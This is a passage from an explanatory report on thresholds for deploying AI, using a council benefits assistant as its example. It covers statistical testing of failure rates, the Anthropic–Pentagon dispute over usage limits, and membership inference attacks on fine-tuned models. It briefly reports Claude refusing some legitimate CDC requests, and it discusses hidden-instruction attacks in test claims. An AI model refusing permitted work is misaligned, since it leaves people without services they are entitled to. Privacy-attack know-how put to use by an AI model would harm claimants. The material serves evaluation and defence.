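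The bail study is good evidence that predictions about individuals can sometimes improve on human judgement. But it was a simulation, and judges who saw the algorithm's scores might have ignored them or followed them selectively. It also compared jail only with release, so it could not show whether reminders would have worked better than either, and it does not answer the objections about contesting decisions and changing behaviour. Wang and colleagues show that developers have a lot to prove, but the flaws they found in eight systems do not show that the officials using such systems have fewer, and a judge's hunch is also hard to contest.

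A presumption against these systems, which a developer can overcome with evidence, fits both studies better than a permanent ban. The council could refuse any tool that predicts claimants' behaviour until the supplier has answered all seven objections in writing and shown that the tool does better than the council's current decisions on the same cases. The fraud team would struggle to meet the second requirement because it does not know whether the claimants it never investigated were honest, and its cases were not assigned at random to strict and lenient investigators.

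The urgency flag is also partly a prediction, because it concerns what may happen to a claimant within three weeks. It is easier to justify because it draws on facts in the claim, such as an eviction date, and because a caseworker checks every claim it leaves unflagged.

### What model providers forbid

Providers of general-purpose models prohibit some uses by contract. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban much of what Article 5 of the AI Act bans, including social scoring, predicting crime solely from a profile, and inferring emotions at work or in education. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids using its models to decide on parole or sentencing, so using them this way would break the policy even if they outperformed judges. The AI Act, by contrast, treats many uses in courts and policing as high-risk and allows them under conditions.

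Many contractual limits allow a use as long as a human checks the result. OpenAI's policies prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas that include essential government services. Google's prohibited use policy of December 2024 has a similar rule for decisions that harm people's rights, with social welfare among its examples. If the council's assistant ran on either company's model, rejecting claims automatically would probably breach the provider's terms. The council should still keep its own exclusion, because a provider can change its policy or make an exception for a customer without consulting anyone else.

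The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For those systems, the provider's contract may be the only document that rules out specific uses, and in 2026 the US government challenged one such restriction.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the defence department's contract allowed more than Anthropic's commercial policy, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see how the department used the model.

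In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. That day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk to national security. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

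Anthropic had a different reason for each restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company considers domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Better test results could in principle end the first refusal, but they would not address the objections to surveillance. A provider that refuses a use because its system is not yet reliable enough should specify what evidence would change its decision, so that customers can distinguish the refusal from a permanent ban.

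The department's central argument was about who decides. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations and said the department needed the models for every lawful purpose. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for that. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued similarly for the America First Policy Institute that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

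The department also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But according to the evidence before the district court, Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a deployed model. The department then argued instead that a future version might arrive deliberately corrupted. Limits trained into a model are a separate concern, because they can interrupt work without anyone at the company acting. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

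Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She pointed out that the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

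The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the designation under the other law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, Reuters reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

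The courts split partly because they were applying different statutes. The government had called the two designations "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But both courts considered whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and reached opposite answers. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed elsewhere. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so the rulings concern how a government may treat a supplier that refuses a use and leave open whether the refusal was right.

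On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

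## How is a numerical threshold set and tested?

When Anthropic's chief executive objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, he implied that some failure rate would be low enough. Most ordinary deployments depend on setting such a limit. The council's managers asked what share of urgent claims they could tolerate missing after the caseworker's skim, and settled on 1 per cent. They can check that figure against costs and benefits, but they also need a trial large enough to show that the assistant meets it.

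### The break-even failure rate

Suppose each case a system handles brings a benefit *B*, each harmful error costs *L*, and errors occur in a share *p* of cases. The average case is then worth *B* − *pL*. Deployment pays only while this is above zero, which means

*p* < *B*/*L*.

Suppose the assistant saves £4 of staff time per claim, and a missed urgent claim costs £2,000 on average, including rent arrears, emergency accommodation and distress. The break-even rate is 4/2,000, or 0.2 per cent, so two missed urgent claims in every thousand claims. The loss would be larger if errors also exposed sensitive records.

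The break-even rate is a share of all claims, while the council's stop condition uses a share of urgent ones. If 50 of every 1,000 claims are urgent, the break-even rate of two misses per 1,000 claims is 4 per cent of urgent claims, four times the managers' limit. In the trial week, the assistant missed one urgent claim. It saved £4,000 and did £2,000 of harm, so it passed the break-even test but failed the council's.

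*B* has to be net of the costs of using the system. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, modelled the use of language models in security operations centres, where analysts sort through alerts about possible attacks. From the time saved they subtracted the cost of running the model, checking its output and redoing the tasks it got wrong. Most combinations of model and price lost money. The profitable ones used accurate models with little uncertainty about their performance. Autonomy made the biggest difference. Full autonomy raised the investment that the most accurate models could support from about 10 per cent of baseline operating costs to between 80 and 90 per cent. Removing the penalty for rework raised it only to 20 per cent.

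The caseworker's skim takes up much of the staff time, but it caught four of the five misses in the trial. Without it, the week's harm would have come to £10,000. The council therefore has to recalculate *p* before it uses the same arithmetic to decide whether the saving in staff time justifies dropping the skim.

*L* is harder to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call it the price of error, meaning the amount the deploying organisation would pay to avoid one error. For medical diagnosis, they multiply a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a lawsuit, which they put at about one in 1,500. This gives $333, although they also describe their estimate as about $1,000. A hospital that gains $5 per diagnosis would break even at an error rate of 1.5 per cent if each error cost $333, or 0.5 per cent if it cost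 $1,000. They recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices, since the best choice of model often stays the same.

Most misdiagnosed patients never sue, so this method leaves out their injuries. The council would make the same mistake if it counted only the losses to its own budget. If £400 of the £2,000 falls on that budget, its break-even rate would be 1 per cent of all claims, or ten missed urgent claims a week. It should count everyone's losses, although this doesn't answer the objection that the council gains while claimants bear the harm.

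A separate cap on the risk to any person or group answers this objection, because saved staff time cannot offset a breach of it. The council's limit of 1 per cent of urgent claims is such a cap. Zellinger and Thomson show that, under certain mathematical conditions, a set of prices and a set of caps lead to the same choice of system, so a cap also implies a price. One per cent of urgent claims is 0.05 per cent of all claims, which would be the break-even rate if a missed claim cost £8,000. If the managers think £8,000 is absurdly high or low, they should say so before the trial. Otherwise the council should apply both limits, and the stricter one will determine the result.

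### Why a clean trial is not enough

If the provider runs 500 claims through the assistant and finds no harmful errors, the estimated error rate is zero. But an assistant with a true rate of 0.4 per cent, twice the break-even figure, would make no harmful errors in 500 claims about one time in seven. The council therefore needs an upper bound that the true rate is unlikely to exceed.

If the failure rate is *p* and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.2 per cent therefore requires about 1,500 cases without a failure.

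*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) states the principle it applies to its own evaluation method: "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count". None of the 20 components set off a false signal, which gives an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the false-signal rate. That was acceptable only because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20 per cent beforehand.

A test can also allow some failures. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses the general formula, in which the bound is the highest true rate that would still give a result this good, or better, at least 5 per cent of the time. With two failures the bound is about 6.3/*n*, so the council would need about 3,150 cases. The larger test costs more but is fairer to a good system:

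| Failures allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 2,370 | 31% | 67% |
| 2 | 3,150 | 39% | 79% |
| 5 | 5,260 | 57% | 95% |

An assistant that makes half as many errors as the limit allows would fail the smallest test more than three times out of four. A council that can test only 1,500 cases should therefore expect to reject good systems. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) gives the extreme case of a rule that never releases anything, which makes no false releases but is worthless. The council also has to choose a row of the table in advance, because a provider that plans for 1,500 claims without a failure, sees one failure and extends the trial to 2,370 gets a second chance to pass.

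Testing the council's cap on missed urgent claims takes a longer trial than testing the break-even rate. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 urgent claims without a miss, or six weeks of claims at 50 a week. The original trial had one miss in 50, which gives an upper bound of 9.1 per cent on the miss rate. With no misses the bound would still have been 5.8 per cent, so the trial could not have shown that the assistant met the limit.

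Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to published safety tests of language models. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, can at best show that a model's harm rate is below 0.57 per cent. A model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would give no harmful answers on it 59 per cent of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take 2,995 prompts, or 29,956 if the true rate were 0.01 per cent.

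The 95 per cent standard is only a convention. Kaur bases the required strength of evidence on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose deploying an unsafe system would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, and the system is as likely to be unsafe as safe before testing. To justify deployment, a clean result must then shift the odds in favour of safety by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means an error rate of 0.2 per cent and "safe" means half that, the council would need about 4,600 clean claims, three times as many as the conventional standard requires.

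### Small groups

An average error rate can hide the fact that one group suffers most of the errors. Suppose claimants who write poor English make up 5 per cent of claims, so that a trial of 1,500 includes about 75 of them. Even if the system makes no errors on those claims, the upper bound on the group's error rate is still about 4 per cent. Errors at that rate would alone use up the 0.2 per cent allowance for all claims. So even after a trial with no errors, the council could barely rule out that nearly all the permitted harm falls on these claimants.

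To show a rate below 0.2 per cent for the group, the council would need 1,500 claims from that group, which would take 30 weeks to arrive. It can save time by drawing extra claims from its archive, as long as it weights them correctly when calculating the overall rate. It could also accept a looser limit for each group, such as 1 per cent, which takes 300 claims. But it has to name the groups before testing, because anyone who searches enough groups afterwards will find a bad one by chance, and a provider could pick the divisions that look best.

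If a system must pass in every group, adding groups makes a good system more likely to fail without making a bad one more likely to pass. With ten groups and a 90 per cent chance of passing in each, an acceptable system would pass all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. Testing several competing systems, by contrast, makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck.

In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build both effects into a test for programs that improve themselves by proposing edited copies. An edited copy must improve on the targeted tasks and perform at least as well as required on control tasks. To avoid wrongly accepting a copy, they require stronger evidence when more copies compete, but not when each copy must pass more groups of tasks.

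### Trying again after a failure

Suppose the assistant's true error rate is exactly 0.2 per cent, which gives it a 5 per cent chance of passing the 1,500-case test. It fails, the provider makes a change that does not affect the error rate, and the council tests it again. Over five independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. A council that keeps retesting and deploys once the assistant passes is using a much weaker standard than the one it wrote down.

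Checking the results as they come in causes the same problem if the tester can stop whenever they look favourable. *SLOACI* (2025), a paper about online experiments, calls this "peeking" and notes that it inflates the false positive rate when the statistics assume a fixed sample size.

The council should use new claims for each attempt. Otherwise the provider can fix how the system handles the claims that failed without fixing how it handles similar ones. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release procedure for a marketing assistant in which developers add earlier failures to the question bank. This is a good way to stop old faults from returning. But the bank is then not a random sample of future questions, so its pass rate cannot bound the error rate in use.

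The 23 per cent problem remains even if each attempt uses new claims, because that calculation already assumed independent tests. The council also has to share one allowance for error among all the attempts. It could allow a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly passing on the first attempt, 1.25 per cent on the second, and halve it for each attempt after that, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. The first attempt then needs about 1,840 clean claims, the second 2,190 and the third 2,540. Each attempt needs about 350 more claims than the last, which gives the provider a reason to fix the assistant properly before trying again.

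Sequential designs let testers check the results after every case without weakening the standard. The best known is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts for AI agents because each trial can cost up to a dollar. In a simple one-sided version, the council compares an error rate of 0.2 per cent of claims with a rate of 0.05 per cent. After each claim, it calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at the lower rate than at the higher one. It approves the assistant once that ratio reaches 20. An assistant with an error rate at the 0.2 per cent limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever being approved, no matter how often the council checks the results.

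Approval takes about 2,000 claims if there are no errors, and each error adds about 920 more. The minimum is higher than the 1,500 claims of a fixed trial, but one error does not end the trial, and the council can stop early if the assistant is clearly failing. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related tool, the confidence sequence, which is a series of ranges calculated as results arrive, with a stated chance that every range contains the true rate.

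Such methods can save a lot of testing. Wang and colleagues tried theirs on six recorded runs in which a language model rewrote its own instructions. It reached a verdict after reading an average of 19.4 per cent of the available scores, with no wrong verdicts. A version that assumed the worst about every unread score needed 39.9 per cent. But the guarantee covers only what the remaining scores on each round's fixed set of tasks would show. A council that wants to know about next month's claims needs a sample that represents them.

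### No worse than current practice

The council could replace the absolute limit with a requirement that the assistant miss urgent claims no more often than caseworkers do without it. Statisticians check this with a non-inferiority test. No finite test can show that two rates are exactly equal, so the tester chooses a margin, the largest worsening that would still be acceptable, and has to show that any true worsening is smaller than that.

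The break-even formula gives an upper limit for the margin. If caseworkers alone make harmful errors at a rate *p*₀, only the extra errors count against the assistant, so deployment does more good than harm only while *p* − *p*₀ is less than *B*/*L*. In the council's case, this limit is 0.2 percentage points of all claims.

Comparisons usually need more data than absolute limits because both rates are uncertain. Suppose caseworkers and the assistant each miss 2 per cent of urgent claims, and the council would accept the assistant's miss rate being up to one percentage point higher. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing, at the usual standard, that the assistant is within that margin, the council would need about 2,400 urgent claims for each, compared with 300 with no misses for its absolute limit. Kaur gives a similar figure for language models, where detecting a fall in the harm rate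 from 1 to 0.5 per cent takes about 3,680 prompts per model. Testing the assistant and the caseworkers on the same claims reduces the number needed if they tend to miss the same ones.

A loose margin can make the test meaningless. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a government pilot in which a language model replaces one of two people who score tenders. There is no correct score, so they measured how often the two reviewers were inconsistent. On 200 synthetic tenders, the rate was 3.0 per cent for two people and 2.8 per cent for a person and the model. They present this as evidence that the new process is at least as reliable as the old one.

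A difference of 0.2 points in 200 tenders is less than half a tender. The margin was 5 per cent, which is larger than the human rate. If the margin applies to the difference between the rates, the new process could be inconsistent in 8 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often as people are, and still pass. In their final calculation, Lee and colleagues instead compare the margin directly with the 2.8 per cent, which would still let inconsistency rise by two-thirds. As in the fraud team's study, agreement also does not prove accuracy.

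Comparing each new version only with the last one can lower the standard step by step. If each version's miss rate may be one percentage point higher than the last, five updates could raise it from 2 to 7 per cent without a failed test. The council can prevent this by always comparing new versions with the caseworkers' original miss rate.

An absolute limit makes more sense when current practice is poor, since matching a bad process is not enough. A comparison with current practice makes more sense when no process comes near the absolute limit and refusing the system would leave people worse off. If caseworkers miss 5 per cent of urgent claims, an assistant that misses 2 per cent would help claimants even though it fails the council's limit.

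### Composite scores and separate limits

Some organisations combine all their measurements into one number. Lee and colleagues give an example of statistical reasoning in which a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18 is acceptable because the organisation's limit is 0.25. They do not say in the example what went into the score or how uncertain it is. If the score is a plain average of five risks, four could be 0.05 and the fifth 0.70. If the 0.70 is the risk of missing an urgent claim, the assistant should stay switched off, but the managers would see only a score well below the limit.

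Lee and colleagues also ask organisations to declare in advance how they will combine their measures and to carry the uncertainty through the calculation. Both are useful, but even an average declared in advance can hide the 0.70.

*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) gives a real example of this problem. Alsayed, who works at an AI assurance firm, scored versions of a facial-recognition model on four measures of fairness and stability, with weights chosen by judgement. One retrained version scored 0.52, against 0.48 for the original, and moved into a milder category of concern. Yet it was less accurate (75.1 per cent against 78.1) and wrongly rejected more people on average (50.8 per cent against 42.9), and the gap in wrongful rejections between demographic groups grew slightly. The score rose because small improvements on the other measures outweighed these declines.

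Separate limits avoid the problem. Maiorano's release procedure required each build, or version of the software, to meet all five of its limits: task success of at least 80 per cent, context kept in 90 per cent of long conversations, 95 per cent of safety tests passed, sources cited in 80 per cent of the answers that need them, and 95 per cent of responses within 15 seconds. Engineers reviewed builds that failed narrowly, and a score below 70 per cent of any target meant immediate rejection.

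Over 38 test runs, the procedure rejected two builds, both because they cited sources in only half the answers that needed them. The first scored 100 per cent for task success, 100 for context, 97 for safety and 50 for sources. These scores average 86.75 per cent, and the four limits average 86.25, so a procedure that compared averages would have approved the build. Maiorano also recalculated all the decisions without the limit on sources and found that both rejected builds would have passed.

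The study is weaker as a guide to choosing the limits. Maiorano set them mainly from the system's past performance, with some room for variation, rather than from the harm failures would do. The tests were also small, with 13 to 133 questions per run. Two runs of 13 questions had perfect scores and led to approval, but 13 successes out of 13 show only that the failure rate is probably below 21 per cent, which is not quite enough to establish even the required 80 per cent success rate.

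Separate limits can conflict, as the council's limits on missed claims and false alarms do. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* advises teams to map such conflicts, set a limit for each measure, reconsider thresholds where criteria conflict, and record the reasons for the final thresholds. The council should reconsider its thresholds before the trial.

The assistant's own settings matter as much as the council's limits, because a supplier could change the verdict by changing one setting. Alsayed tested facial recognition at different cut-offs, the scores above which the system gives a positive answer. Alsayed's scheme classed deployment as blocked at cut-offs between 0.20 and 0.35, restricted between 0.72 and 0.78, and acceptable above 0.78.

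The council's stop condition should state the cut-off at which the assistant will run, and staff should not be able to change it after approval without a new test. Trying slightly higher and lower cut-offs would show whether a small change could make the assistant fail. The provider must choose the cut-off using different claims from those in the final test, because trying ten settings on the test claims and keeping the best would give the assistant ten chances to pass.

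### Where the statistics fail

All the sample sizes above are calculated for independent cases, but test cases often come in families of similar ones. If an advice charity helps many claimants and uses the same standard letter for each, an assistant that misreads one letter will probably misread the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction for this, dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With ten claims per family and a correlation of 0.1, the council's 1,500 claims carry about as much information as 790 independent ones. As a rough guide, the upper bound rises from 0.2 to nearly 0.4 per cent.

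Reports often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur cites the documentation for Anthropic's older Claude 2 model, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many responses were harmful. The figures put a bound on the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but users would want to know the share of responses that are harmful.

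A failure rate measured in a trial depends on the mix of cases in that trial, so it may differ in real use. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that hardware parts fail at random, at measurable rates, while software fails systematically, because of faults in its design. The assistant misses certain kinds of claims, and those kinds made up one in 500 claims in the trial. A summer trial may have included few claims from people who cannot pay for heating.

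Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, so this doesn't show that the test prompts are poor imitations of real attacks. But a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless there is reason to think the test cases resemble real ones. The council can have such a reason if it draws its test claims at random from recent ones, though it will have to draw a new sample and test again when the claims change.

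If none of the council's 200 test claims with hidden instructions succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.5 per cent, but only for attacks drawn from the same source as those 200. It does not cover a determined claimant who tries something new. More attempts by the same tester help less than they seem to, because each builds on the last. Kaur would count an expert's campaign of 100 linked attempts as one trial, and would count a second only if someone else started again from the beginning.

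A failed attack is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system. Testers can check this by attacking a system they know to be vulnerable. Suppose an attack method breaks 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones, while test prompts draw harm from an unsafe system only once in 1,000 attempts. Kaur calculates that one failed campaign then provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 prompts that produce no harm. If the method breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often, its failure provides no evidence of safety.

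The test result depends on how accurately the grader, whether a person or a program, identifies failures. If the council's grader detects only 80 per cent of harmful errors, 1,500 apparently clean claims show only that the error rate is below 0.25 per cent, and the council would need 1,875 to show that it is below 0.2 per cent. False alarms are a bigger problem. A grader that wrongly marks one good result in 500 as a failure will report about three failures in 1,500 claims, so a flawless assistant would pass the zero-failure test only 5 per cent of the time. The council should have people recheck every reported failure, and should plant known errors to measure how many the grader misses.

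Many developers use a second language model as the grader. In Maiorano's check on 60 cases, such a judge's agreement with the release procedure was little better than chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This was partly because the judge received only the text of the answers, so it could not detect slow responses or requests sent to the wrong component. It also found poor content that the procedure had missed, so neither could replace the other.

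No stopping rule can separate good work from bad if the evidence looks the same for both. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* proves that releasing at least 80 per cent of the tasks a system can do, and at most 5 per cent of those it cannot, requires the records of the two groups to differ by at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

If a harm would occur once in 100,000 uses, a tester needs about 300,000 clean cases to bound its rate at that level. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical ceiling and calculates that, for a suspected failure rate below about one in 70,000, a clean result from that many trials would not even halve the odds that the system fails at that rate rather than at half that rate. A single observed failure is much stronger evidence. With 520 prompts and a suspected rate of one in 10,000, it provides about 26 times as much evidence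 as a clean result. For severe and rare harms, an organisation can therefore reasonably write a stop condition that one confirmed failure triggers, but it cannot treat the absence of failures as permission to proceed.

For such harms, Kaur advises organisations to stop asking for larger benchmarks, state that clean results cannot certify the system, and name the other evidence behind the decision. Khlaaf doubts that organisations can set a tolerable level of risk at all, because AI systems fail in new ways that nobody has yet been able to quantify as engineers do for control systems. The council can accept that doubt for missed claims, because it can count them and partly correct them. A developer whose model might help someone attack a power grid has no comparable record of failures and no safe way to collect one.

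## How should thresholds change with the sensitivity of the data?

The council put the cost of a missed urgent claim at £2,000 when the assistant read only the claim form and its attachments. If the council adds records from claimants' doctors so that the assistant can recognise illnesses that make a delay dangerous, the task stays the same, but mistakes can do more harm.

Leaks of sensitive data do more harm, partly because a claimant can change a phone number but not a psychiatric history. Errors about sensitive data also do more harm. Suppose a doctor writes that a claimant no longer needs help injecting insulin, and the assistant's summary leaves out the words "help injecting". A caseworker might then cut her award. Encryption and access controls would not prevent this, because only authorized people saw the record.

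Data that looks harmless can be revealing too. A bank statement showing three taxi fares a week to a dialysis clinic suggests kidney disease. Twelve experts advising the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, warned in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI can combine scattered facts to infer things about a person that no single record contains, and can cross-reference datasets to identify people in anonymised data. So the council would be handling health information even if it left out the medical records.

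### What a classification settles

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), known as the GDPR, gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. A note to the online text of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lists these categories. They include data about a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, trade union membership, and political, religious or philosophical views. They also include genetic data and biometric data that identifies someone.

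The list helps to settle which legal duties apply, but it doesn't rank data by sensitivity, so a flu jab and an HIV diagnosis both count simply as health data. It also omits the new address of a woman hiding from a violent former partner, although exposing it could get her killed.

US federal agencies use a graded scheme. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199, has them rate each type of information as low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability, according to how much harm a failure could do to the organisation or to individuals. Moderate includes significant harm to individuals short of death or life-threatening injury, and high includes death and life-threatening injury. The hidden address would be high for confidentiality, while many medical records would be moderate.

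A system takes the highest rating of any information in it, a rule NIST calls the high-water mark. One folder of refuge addresses would give the whole assistant a high rating for confidentiality, so the council has a good reason to keep that folder out.

The ratings still require judgement. In one of NIST's examples, the managers of a power plant raise a control system's confidentiality rating from low to moderate because a low rating understates the harm of exposing how the system works. A rating measures only severity, and NIST tells agencies to combine it with information about threats and vulnerabilities. NIST's definition of integrity concerns unauthorised changes to information, so it doesn't clearly cover an authorised assistant that misreports a record without altering it.

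Neither scheme determines who may receive the data. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of a patient who would expect a physician, but not a bank's loan officer, to see their medical data. Researchers call this idea contextual integrity. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A diagnosis may belong in a caseworker's summary of a disability claim but not in a letter to the claimant's landlord. The council's use statement should therefore list who may receive each type of data.

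### The threshold for medical records

Suppose disclosing a claimant's medical record to someone who should not see it costs £20,000 on average, instead of £2,000. If the assistant still saves £4 per claim, the break-even rate falls from 0.2 to 0.02 per cent. The number of cases the council must test without a disclosure rises from about 1,500 to about 15,000. If one claim in ten comes with a medical record, the council receives 100 such claims a week, and the test would take almost three years.

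Even 0.02 per cent is too high, because the £4 has to cover every kind of harm. At the rate in the council's trial, missed urgent claims already cost £2 per claim. That leaves £2 for disclosures, which halves the tolerable rate to 0.01 per cent and doubles the number of test cases needed to about 30,000.

The calculation also assumes that each disclosure affects only one person. If the assistant keeps 5,000 medical records and an intruder copies them all, the harm at £20,000 each is £100 million, as much as the assistant would save in about 480 years. The harm per person might be lower, since nobody may ever read most of the files. But no trial of individual claims would reveal the risk of a mass theft.

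### Changing the design

Before running a three-year test, the council should ask whether the assistant needs the records. Doctors could instead complete a one-page form stating whether a three-week delay would endanger the claimant. If exposing a form would cost £2,000, the break-even disclosure rate would return to 0.2 per cent and the test would again need 1,500 cases.

If the full records are necessary, the assistant can delete each one after writing the summary. An intruder could then copy at most a day's intake, about 20 records, which would reduce the harm from £100 million to £400,000. Running the model on the council's own computers would keep the records away from the provider, though the council would have to secure those computers and might have to accept a weaker model. The council can also limit the assistant to the record for the current claim, so that it cannot copy a diagnosis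 from another claimant's file into the summary.

Design changes are often easier to test than failure rates. In an afternoon, a tester can try to make the assistant open a second record, and can search logs and backups for copies that should have been deleted. GAO's experts named data persistence as one of ten privacy risks, because data can be hard to remove from an AI system once collected.

Using less data can also make the system perform worse, as the experts pointed out for models in health and finance. If the one-page form caused the assistant to miss one more urgent claim in every thousand, the extra harm would be £2 per claim, half of what the assistant saves. The council should test both versions for missed claims before choosing between them.

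### Measuring what a model reveals about its training data

Some systems do need sensitive data, and their thresholds have to be based on something measurable. Suppose the provider wants to fine-tune its model (train it further) on the council's past disability claims. The council would want to know what someone with access to the fine-tuned model could learn about those claimants.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on disability claims, confirming that someone's record was included reveals that they claimed for a disability. In LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, the attacker trains many reference models on random selections of data, some with the record and some without it. The attacker then checks whether the target model's error on the record looks more like the errors of the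 models trained with the record or those trained without it.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test LiRA on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They report AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training record above a random outside one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. In typical training, where the model sees each record once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. When they trained a small model with two passes over half the data, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Training on the council's claims several times may therefore expose them more, so testers should attack a model trained exactly as the provider intends to train the final one.

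The share of training records that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few outsiders is a better basis for a privacy threshold than an average such as AUC. An attack could identify five claimants with certainty and do no better than chance on thousands of others, and its AUC would still be close to 0.5. In one set of results in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), attacks identified between 0.9 and 7.5 per cent of training records at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The strongest of these attacks flagged training records 7.5 times as often as outside ones. If the attacker began with even odds that a person's record was in the training data, a flag would raise that probability to about 88 per cent.

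The council could set a stop condition that applies if an attack identifies more than 2 per cent of training records at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The condition should name the attack, because a weak one can fail even when a model leaks information about its training records. Hayes and colleagues note that attacks that needed less computation often did no better than guessing, while LiRA easily beat chance. They used 128 reference models for most of their experiments, so the provider or a specialist should run the test rather than a benefits office.

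Models can also reproduce passages from their training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between extracting training text and membership inference success, so testers need to run both tests even if a model passes one. Before fine-tuning, testers can plant invented claims in the data, then try to make the fine-tuned model repeat them. If they plant 300 and recover none, the upper bound on the recovery rate is about 1 per cent, but only for the prompts they tried and for claims that appear as often as the planted ones. Recovering a single real medical letter this way should be enough to stop the release.

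### What differential privacy guarantees

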